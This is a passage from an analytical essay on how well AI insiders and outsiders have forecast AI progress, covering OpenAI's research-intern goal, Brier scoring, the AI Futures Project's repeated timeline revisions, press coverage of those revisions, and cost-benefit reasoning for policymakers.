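In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips by September 2026, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quoted his caveat that "we may totally fail at this goal". These are targets rather than predictions, so the results can only show whether OpenAI meets its goals.

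On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". Altman's original post had given no test for an intern, so OpenAI relied on a later definition of its own, which requires only that the system do well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its "own metrics".

The definition is a fair description of a human intern, who also needs direction. But a stricter judge could have expected the system to complete a day's task without help, and by that standard the result is doubtful. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' work. OpenAI did not say whether the intern ran on as many chips as Altman had promised.

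This still counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company named a date eleven months ahead for something that did not exist, and by that date its agents were doing a good deal of what the name suggests. It would be more persuasive if OpenAI had first published a test for whether the prediction had come true. The March 2028 prediction needs a test too, because Fortune describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision. OpenAI could build the supervised system without building the one Fortune describes.

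### Misses in both directions

Self-driving cars are the standard example of technologists promising too much. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". That prediction was wrong under any definition of "robotaxi". Tesla had none in 2020 and opened a small service in Texas only in June 2025. By then Musk had predicted nearly every year for about a decade that full autonomy was about a year away. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did get driverless taxis working in several American cities, but its fleet was only about 2,000 in August 2025. Musk is also one of the three people who have published a date for the full automation of AI research, and his date is the earliest.

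A more recent prediction underestimated progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. OpenAI has since announced results on other long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859.

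Taken literally, OpenAI's forecast was not false, since a system that can make large discoveries can presumably make small ones too. But anyone who planned around it would have been about two years late. The forecast also fits badly with the theory that AI companies always exaggerate, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to promise major discoveries in 2026 but promised only minor ones.

### Scoring with the Brier score

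The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used, measures how wrong a forecast was. It squares the difference between the forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. It works for any forecast that gives a probability, and it shows the size of the error, which words like "missed" and "broadly right" don't.

Amodei gave no probability for his forecast that AI would write 90% of code, but Redwood's writer suggested that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance of success within six. AI did not reach 90% in time, so the forecast's Brier score (its squared error, where lower is better) is 0.65², or about 0.42. A 30% forecast would have scored 0.09. Amodei's score on this question is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

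The score also has a useful property for judging people with something to sell. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*. The forecaster's score will on average be:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the best strategy is to announce the probability they believe. An executive who correctly believes 65% but announces 90% to please investors adds about 0.06 to the average score. That difference is small for one forecast but would be noticeable over a hundred.

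### How outsiders did

The Forecasting Research Institute has the best record of what outsiders expected. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

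Both groups underestimated AI progress, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated it the most. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
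| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests the reading of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the groups had been well calibrated, about half of these figures would be above 50%, but all eight are below. There are only four results, all from the same few years of rapid progress, so they could reflect one surprise rather than four separate ones, but it was a large one. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both about twice as bad as Amodei's 0.42 on code.

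Three years later, when language models' abilities were widely known, the institute started a new panel with monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Tetlock and Narayanan, reported the first results from 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier labs. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, and 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%.

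The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The Riemann proof settled that question about a year after Murphy and colleagues published. The median expert's 60% scores a respectable 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how surprising the date was. A 60% chance over fifteen years, with the same risk each year, works out to only about 6% a year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance. A forecast can be on the right side of 50% and still be a poor guide to when something will happen, which is what a timeline is supposed to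 predict.

Murphy and colleagues contrasted their panel's forecasts with those of lab leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. If the lab staff on the panel answered like others in industry, they expected slower progress than their own leaders did. So far, progress in mathematics has favored the leaders' faster timelines.

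At least one outsider has also predicted better than an insider. Redwood's writer had predicted that the 90% Amodei forecast would not be reached on time, and guessed that a full forecast would have earned "a little over 1 bit" more credit than Amodei's. A one-bit advantage means giving twice as much probability to what happened. The same post put the median date for automating research engineering at a leading AI company around the start of 2032, which is too far off to score yet.

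### A short and selective record

There are too few of these results to show who predicts best. A perfectly calibrated insider who makes five independent predictions at 70% each has a 47% chance of getting three or fewer right, which would look like overconfidence. Another insider, who also says 70% each time but is right only half the time, has a 19% chance of getting at least four right and looking excellent.

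Insiders' predictions are not independent of one another. The accuracy of nearly all the recent ones depends on how fast AI has improved since 2023. If progress had stalled, most of the insiders who predicted rapid advances would have been wrong together. Someone who always predicts that advances will come soon will look accurate when progress is fast, even if their reasoning is poor.

The predictions people remember are also a biased sample. Critics bring up Amodei's 90% prediction and Musk's robotaxi predictions because they failed, while insiders cite their successes. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years, and he argued that the same trends pointed to Nobel-level models next. If he remembered correctly, that forecast was impressive, but listeners can't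 tell how many other forecasts from 2019 he left out. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the companies check forecasts against outcomes, which would deal with selection by both critics and insiders.

Most of the statements in the first table had no probability, and half were only about what AI could or may do, so few of them can be given a Brier score.

### Near-term abilities and wider effects

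Insiders have a reasonably good record of predicting what AI will be able to do within a year or two. They were right that AI would soon write most of their own code, carry out research tasks and hold a conversation like an educated person. In November 2025 OpenAI also expected that AI would "soon" handle tasks that take people days, and within a year it did. Over the same period, the outsiders in the institute's studies usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. A legislator who had to choose between the two groups' forecasts of whether models will improve quickly next year should probably lean towards the insiders'.

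The record is a much weaker guide to exact dates. Amodei's 90% prediction took about three times as long to come true as the midpoint of his range. If Clark's forecast slipped by the same factor, his median for a model that trains its own successor would move from August 2028 to early 2033. Applying that correction would be rash, because the discoveries OpenAI forecast came earlier than it expected. But a range from somewhat before 2028 to the early 2030s summarizes this record better than any single year.

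Clark's milestone is also harder than most of the milestones insiders have predicted correctly. A system that builds its successor alone would have to choose which problems to work on, whereas people choose them for OpenAI's intern. No insider prediction about that ability has reached its target date.

Insiders have been worse at predicting effects in the wider world, and the clearest example is Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020. Amodei's figure for code was close to correct within Anthropic long before it was across the industry. OpenAI was more careful in November 2025, when it predicted that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues' median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

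## How have insiders revised their dates, and what does a revision show?

Outsiders can also compare an insider's forecast with one the same person made a year or two earlier. This requires several dated forecasts of the same milestone, which few insiders have published. Kokotajlo has by far the fullest record. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he runs, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists his forecasts since 2018. The project has published three updates since that post.

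Kokotajlo became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027.

### Kokotajlo's dates from 2018 to 2026

The project now forecasts three main milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The project defines AGI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

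The table gives Kokotajlo's median for each milestone, except in the last row, where he and his co-authors said only that the milestone would "likely" arrive in 2027.

| When | Milestone | Date | Reason listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-level AI | About 2070 | None |
| Early 2020 | Human-level AI | About 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | None |
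| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | A colleague's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding |
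| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Several methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The two earliest dates are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30%, and his colleague Eli Lifland later guessed that this implied a median of around 2070.

By the end of 2022, the median date had moved earlier by more than forty years. It stayed at 2027 for two years, moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and has since moved earlier.

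AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most detailed reasons for any of these moves. In April Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. The new model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to lower his requirement for an automated coder, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is roughly six months, or about a third of the whole move.

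By August his median for the same milestone was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a simple calculation that shows how sensitive such dates are to their inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He guessed that the gain (the amount above 1) doubled every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers once AI made coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.6 months. With that figure the same calculation gives November 2027, so shortening the doubling time by six weeks moves the date six months earlier.

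Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the team's models, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their replacement methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

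### Changes of definition

Some of the differences in the table are not revisions. The "point of no return" is the time after which people can no longer change how things turn out, and it could come before AGI. So Kokotajlo may have moved his forecast by less than twenty years during 2020, even though the dates in the table are twenty years apart.

A reader could also miss a real revision by comparing different milestones. In August, Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028, and he used that date in his Senate testimony in September. In November the team's date for the same milestone was 2027, so he had moved it earlier by about a year or more. A reader who instead compared the November date with his August date for an automated coder, November 2027, would see no change.

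In August the team also changed the assumptions behind its forecasts. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project had implied that its dates allowed for delays caused by governments, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. From then on, the team based all its dates on AI advancing as fast as technically possible. Such a change can make a milestone seem much more likely even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and sees a 25% chance that governments will delay it past that year. The overall probability is 45%, but under the new assumption the forecaster would publish 60%.

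The title *AI 2027* caused similar confusion. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, his median was 2028. The team kept the earlier year because it was still the mode, the single most likely year. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note explaining this.

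### Other people at the labs

Other insiders' statements are harder to compare, mostly because they are vague. *AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In October 2026 a headline reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "now expects" it within three. The second figure is two years shorter, but 18 months had passed, so the outer limit moved by only six months, from April 2030 to October 2029, and someone who hadn't changed their mind could have made both statements.

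Anthropic has changed its wording on when it expects powerful AI, from "late 2026 or early 2027" to "in the next few years". The new phrase could still include early 2027, so Anthropic may have moved its forecast later or only stated it less precisely. It gave no reason for the change.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the original prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. The writer gave it about a 6% chance, described what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to come true, and wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which would have shown whether the company was changing its mind.

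Clark's forecast from May 2026 is precise, but it is only one forecast, so there are no revisions to examine. It does imply what he should say later.

### Cotra and other outsiders

Ajeya Cotra, who has never worked at a frontier lab, revisited a seven-week-old prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January the best model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person five hours. She predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours because METR had few long tasks. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that take more than eight hours. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

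Getting from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and getting to 100 takes 4.3, so she had nearly doubled the rate of progress she expected. She kept the measure the same, published both numbers and explained the difference, which makes this one of the clearest revisions in the field.

Cotra's November revision had less precise numbers. She called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She named the AI 2027 team among the researchers whose timelines now looked too long, and the team moved its dates four days later.

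Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also attributes a revision to a specific mistake. The writer raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% because AI had turned out to be especially good at software tasks whose results are easy to check. The writer had expected AI to manage such tasks when they were about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the figure seemed to be about twenty times.

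Insiders and outsiders therefore moved in the same direction in 2026, but their moves were less independent than they look. Greenblatt's conversation with Kokotajlo preceded the later date of August 2025. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with her modelling in November, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was partly a concession to Greenblatt's and Lifland's judgement. In April the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automation was coming soon. An outsider who counts Kokotajlo's revision as support for what lab staff believe is therefore partly counting that belief twice.

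### How the press reported the changes

Journalists sometimes report later dates as well as alarming early ones. In January 2026, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, The Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered the later dates.

But according to the AI Futures Project, these stories exaggerated the delay. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the team's old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger because the team's medians had always been later than its mode. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Four of the papers also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's assumptions. Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's.

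The team accepted some blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. One author wrote in the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had contacted every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

The April move to earlier dates got at least some attention. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), an article on a small website about AI tools, opened with the eighteen-month shift. In November, 凤凰网, Nextgov and Defense One covered the new dates, the last two under Croxton's "I was seriously wrong" headline.

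凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) pointed out in the body of the story that METR had only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration. But its summary line said that the forecast had moved five months earlier, when five months was how far the acceleration was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast had moved about a year or more earlier, so here the press understated the revision.

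Well-known newspapers reported a move to later dates, and journalists made mistakes about moves in both directions. But there are too few stories here to tell which kind of move gets more coverage, especially since the list of January stories comes from people complaining about them.

Officials have mostly cited dates without saying whether those dates had changed. In September 2025, the House Oversight Committee heard that the next stage of AI was "just a few years away". Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster, had pushed his median back to the end of 2029 only the month before, but the phrase fit both his old date and his new one, so listeners could not have learned of the change from it. He gave testimony a year after that hearing, and anyone who quotes it now will cite a later date than the one he currently believes.

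### Why a date can slip without a mistake

A median can move later even if the forecaster was right to begin with. Suppose someone thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 to 2035. The median is the end of 2030. If two years pass without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, eight equally likely years remain, and the median is now the end of 2031.

The probability of a fixed event works differently. At the start, this person gives a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. There is a 20% chance that it arrives in the first two years, which would raise that probability to 100%. There is an 80% chance that it doesn't, which would leave three of the eight remaining years, or 37.5%. On average, the new probability is the same as the old one:

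(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 37.5%) = 50%

A calibrated forecaster's probability for a fixed event should not move in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month already has a reason to raise it now.

Mowshowitz used this reasoning to criticize people who changed their timelines sharply after METR's report. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. He thought anyone could have guessed roughly what METR would find, so a large revision showed that the person's earlier timeline had been a mistake. This criticism is fair for people who had ignored the companies, but less so for those who had thought the companies were probably exaggerating and gave real weight to the possibility that they weren't. An outside check should change such people's views a lot, whichever way it comes out.

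A forecaster's median date can move back by a year for every year that passes. If a milestone has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.8 to the power *n*. That falls to one half after 3.1 years, so the median is 3.1 years away. If the milestone hasn't arrived five years later, the median is still 3.1 years away. A critic could point out that the forecaster has postponed the date by five years, but the forecaster's estimate of a 20% chance each year hasn't changed.

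But this excuse gets weaker with each year that passes without the milestone. At 20% a year, the chance of ten years without it is about 11%, so a decade of waiting is already a reason to doubt the 20%. If Musk meant that the chance was at least even each time he said self-driving cars were a year away, then by his own estimates the probability of ten misses in a row was no more than 1 in 1,024.

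Clark's forecast shows how a move to a later date can follow from the original prediction. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gave a 30% chance that a model would be able to train its own successor by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. If 2027 ends without such a model and Clark has learned nothing else, his probability for the end of 2028 should fall from 60% to 43%, because he had put 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points on that year. His median would move beyond 2028, possibly by a long way, since he thinks failure by the end of 2028 would point to a basic flaw in current methods. Newspapers could report this in January 2028 as a retreat, although his May 2026 numbers already implied it.

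### Measuring how much a forecast moves

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to test whether beliefs move too much. It uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a calibrated forecaster,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

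The proof is short. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

A calibrated forecaster expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. This means evidence should, on average, make a forecaster more certain. Someone whose probability swings back and forth without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably reacting to noise.

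Take a forecaster who goes from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, and back to 50%:

| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 60% to 50% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0 |

The forecaster moved from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, and ended back at 50%, as uncertain as before. A calibrated forecaster can follow this path by chance, because the equation concerns averages. Suppose the first piece of evidence was equally likely to lead to 30% or 70%. From 30%, the next had a one-third chance of leading to 60% and a two-thirds chance of leading to 15%. From 60%, the last was equally likely to lead to 50% or 70%. At each step, the probability-weighted average of the possible new forecasts equals the current one. The chance of the whole path is ½ × ⅓ × ½, so about 1 in 12 calibrated forecasters who saw evidence of this kind would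 follow it.

A single sequence of revised dates can't show that someone is a bad forecaster. Testing that requires many forecasters or many questions, preferably on subjects that don't all depend on the same news. Murphy and colleagues' monthly surveys of experts could eventually come closer to this, though the experts would still be reacting to the same AI models.

New data can also give a forecaster good reason to become less certain. If progress turns out to be slow, for example, the possible dates may spread over more years. But an apparent member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that, on average, another year of data should narrow the forecasts, "or else we're messing something up".

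### Testing the real sequences

Kokotajlo published medians more often than probabilities for a fixed event, so applying the test to him takes some guesswork. In January 2025 his median for AGI was 2027, so he must have given AGI by the end of 2030 a probability above 50%, perhaps 70%. A year later his median was December 2030, which puts that probability at about 50%. In November 2026 members of his team gave AGI by the end of 2027 a probability between 35% and 65%, so he might have given AGI by the end of 2030 a probability of 80%.

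With those numbers, movement is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, well above the 0.05 drop in uncertainty, from 0.21 to 0.16. But if his first probability was 60% instead of 70%, movement is 0.10 and the drop in uncertainty is 0.08, so the two are nearly equal.

In this example, all of the excess movement comes from the shift to later dates in 2025. A change that starts from 50% always produces equal movement and reduction in uncertainty, so this test can't detect a problem with the November revision, however large it was. The new assumption that nobody slows AI down may account for some of that revision.

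The slip in 2025 was too large for the passage of time alone to explain. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, his median would have moved from mid-2027 to mid-2028 over the year, but it moved to the end of 2030. He must have learned something, or thought he had. Among his reasons, he said that pretraining seemed to be yielding smaller gains and that progress was slower than in his own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later estimated the pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario had described, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

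Many other people revised their forecasts in the same way. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described how short timelines spread in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By the end of that year, people's forecasts were later than they had been before those models. This pattern suggests a shared overreaction, either when people shortened their timelines or when they lengthened them. Judging by its title, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* addresses a further shift a year later.

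Lifland's record suggests a different problem, which is that he started with too late a date and corrected it too slowly. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and it then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move after the first had been equally likely to go either way, the chance that all four would match the first was 1 in 16. Lifland explained that he had set his starting date by assuming that people interested in AI were biased towards short timelines and adjusting for it. The selection effect is probably real, but his adjustment seems to have been too large.

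He had trouble learning from the corrections, too. In April 2025 his team's model gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he pushed his own median back to 2030 in case the model had missed something. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had pushed it back. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

The word "again" in Cotra's title points to the same weakness. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves can predict the direction of the next surprise, and should correct for it in advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, himself included, had underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggested that it would have been reasonable to read a leader's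 "six months" as six to eighteen months.

Some changes aren't based on any evidence. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at their numbers again and said they were close to Lifland's. The forecaster admitted that their views weren't very stable when they thought about them. Most people's views probably aren't either, so a published revision of a few months may reflect only this instability.

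### Stated reasons and silence

A revision is most useful when the forecaster explains it. Outsiders can check whether the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo said in April. If the doubling time returns to 5.5 months, part of his revision should be undone. Outsiders can't do this with Anthropic's change from "early 2027" to "the next few years".

Even honest forecasters can forget why they changed their dates if they don't write down their reasons. Lifland moved his median from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, and later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made either change. He thought that spending time around people with shorter timelines contributed to the second. If so, his 2035 date was not fully independent of theirs, which matters to anyone counting how many forecasters agree.

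The timing of updates also matters. If forecasters announce only the changes that support their cause, the series can mislead even if each announcement is accurate. The AI Futures Project tries to publish updates every quarter, and it subtitled the April one "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Other work delayed the summer update until August, though, and the team rushed out the November one because it thought the news was urgent.

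A revision should raise trust in a forecaster if the milestone is the same, the reasons are open to checking, and the person has also revised in the other direction when the evidence supported it. Kokotajlo does fairly well on this. In 2025 he moved his dates later and published the changes, although doing so undermined the scenario he was famous for and earned him mocking headlines. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher has stayed at March 2028 since October 2025, through a year in which nearly every careful forecaster changed their mind. It is normal for a target to stay fixed like this, though an equally fixed forecast would suggest that nobody was updating it.

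The same history is a reason to rely less on Kokotajlo's exact date. His median for AGI moved about three and a half years later during 2025 and roughly three years earlier during 2026. The ranges he and his colleagues published in August are a better summary of what they know. Kokotajlo put an 80% chance on an automated coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

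Some of the November revisions may already be reversing. Tadepalli first largely endorsed METR's report in an explanation of it, then decided within weeks that people were changing their views too quickly. He argued that computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, was a likely cause of the acceleration, which would mean that AI contributed less to it. Mowshowitz thought the revisions were in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Anthropic could help test Tadepalli's argument by publishing how much computing power its researchers used for experiments in 2025 and 2026. If the amount grew sharply, Kokotajlo would have a good reason to move his date later again.

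## How should policymakers use forecasts that may be wrong?

If Kokotajlo moves his date later again, a senator who voted for a bill because of the earlier date may wonder whether that vote was a mistake. The answer depends on the bill. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI about Klein's interview with Buchanan, asks what taking AGI seriously would mean for policymakers. A sensible first step is to work out which decisions depend on the date at all.

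### When is a measure worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that AI automates AI research within the period a measure covers. Let *L* be the loss the measure would avert if that happened, and *C* its cost, which the public pays either way. The measure is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a measure would avert a loss of 20, in the same units as its cost, if the forecast event happens. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so it is still worth taking if forecasters lower their estimate from 50% to 20%. If it costs 8, the probability must be above 40%, so the same change in the forecast reverses the decision.

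The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is probably like the measure that costs 1, because it only has a federal agency track progress. Kokotajlo's proposal to move computing power out of AI research is more like the one that costs 8. A senator voting on the monitoring bill can ignore most revisions to timelines, but a senator voting on Kokotajlo's proposal can't.

*L* is easy to overestimate. It covers only the loss that the measure would prevent, not the whole catastrophe. If it covered the whole catastrophe, any bill that mentioned extinction would pass the test.

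Many measures also have benefits that don't depend on AI automating anything. Better security at AI companies would keep out ordinary thieves, for example. Policymakers should subtract those benefits from a measure's cost, and if the benefits cover all of it, the measure is worth taking even if the forecast is wrong.

Timing also matters because some measures take years to put in place. If a new agency needs three years to hire its staff, and there is a 40% chance that automation arrives before it is ready, the agency loses up to 40% of its expected value. A forecast of earlier automation can therefore weaken the case for a slow measure while strengthening the case for a quick one.

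### Can anyone know the numbers?

The rule supports people who think a modest chance justifies preparation, as long as the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm it might prevent. But applying it requires someone to estimate the chance, the burden and the harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that governments would plan for aliens if there were a chance of their arriving by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, used aliens to argue the opposite, saying that if they announced an 80% chance of an alien landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence.

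They argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have no such evidence behind them. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

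Track records can't settle who is right about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a perfect forecaster and a rival who is identical except that the rival never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart by their Brier scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

They also argued that legitimacy requires a government to give people an explanation they could reasonably accept when it restricts what they may do, for instance by limiting the release of open models. A number that a forecaster can't justify doesn't provide that explanation.

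This criticism applies more to *L* than to *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as the automation of AI research, though they warn that such forecasts often use definitions too weak to matter. But the loss averted, *L*, depends on how likely automation is to end in disaster, so two senators who agree on Clark's forecast could still disagree about which measures are worth taking. The tournament's two medians differ by a factor of about eight. If *L* shrank in the same proportion, from 20 to 2.5, the measure costing 1 would be worth taking only if the probability of automation were above 40%, instead of 5%. The measure costing 8 would not be worth taking even if automation were certain.

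A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That is also a confident claim about something nobody can measure. They wanted policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

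Policymakers also can't avoid relying on a probability by declining to state one. A government that rejects a measure it accepts would avert a loss 20 times the measure's cost is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a free country, but it favours the status quo, and waiting for proof is riskier if AI is changing quickly.

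### The danger of believing in 2027

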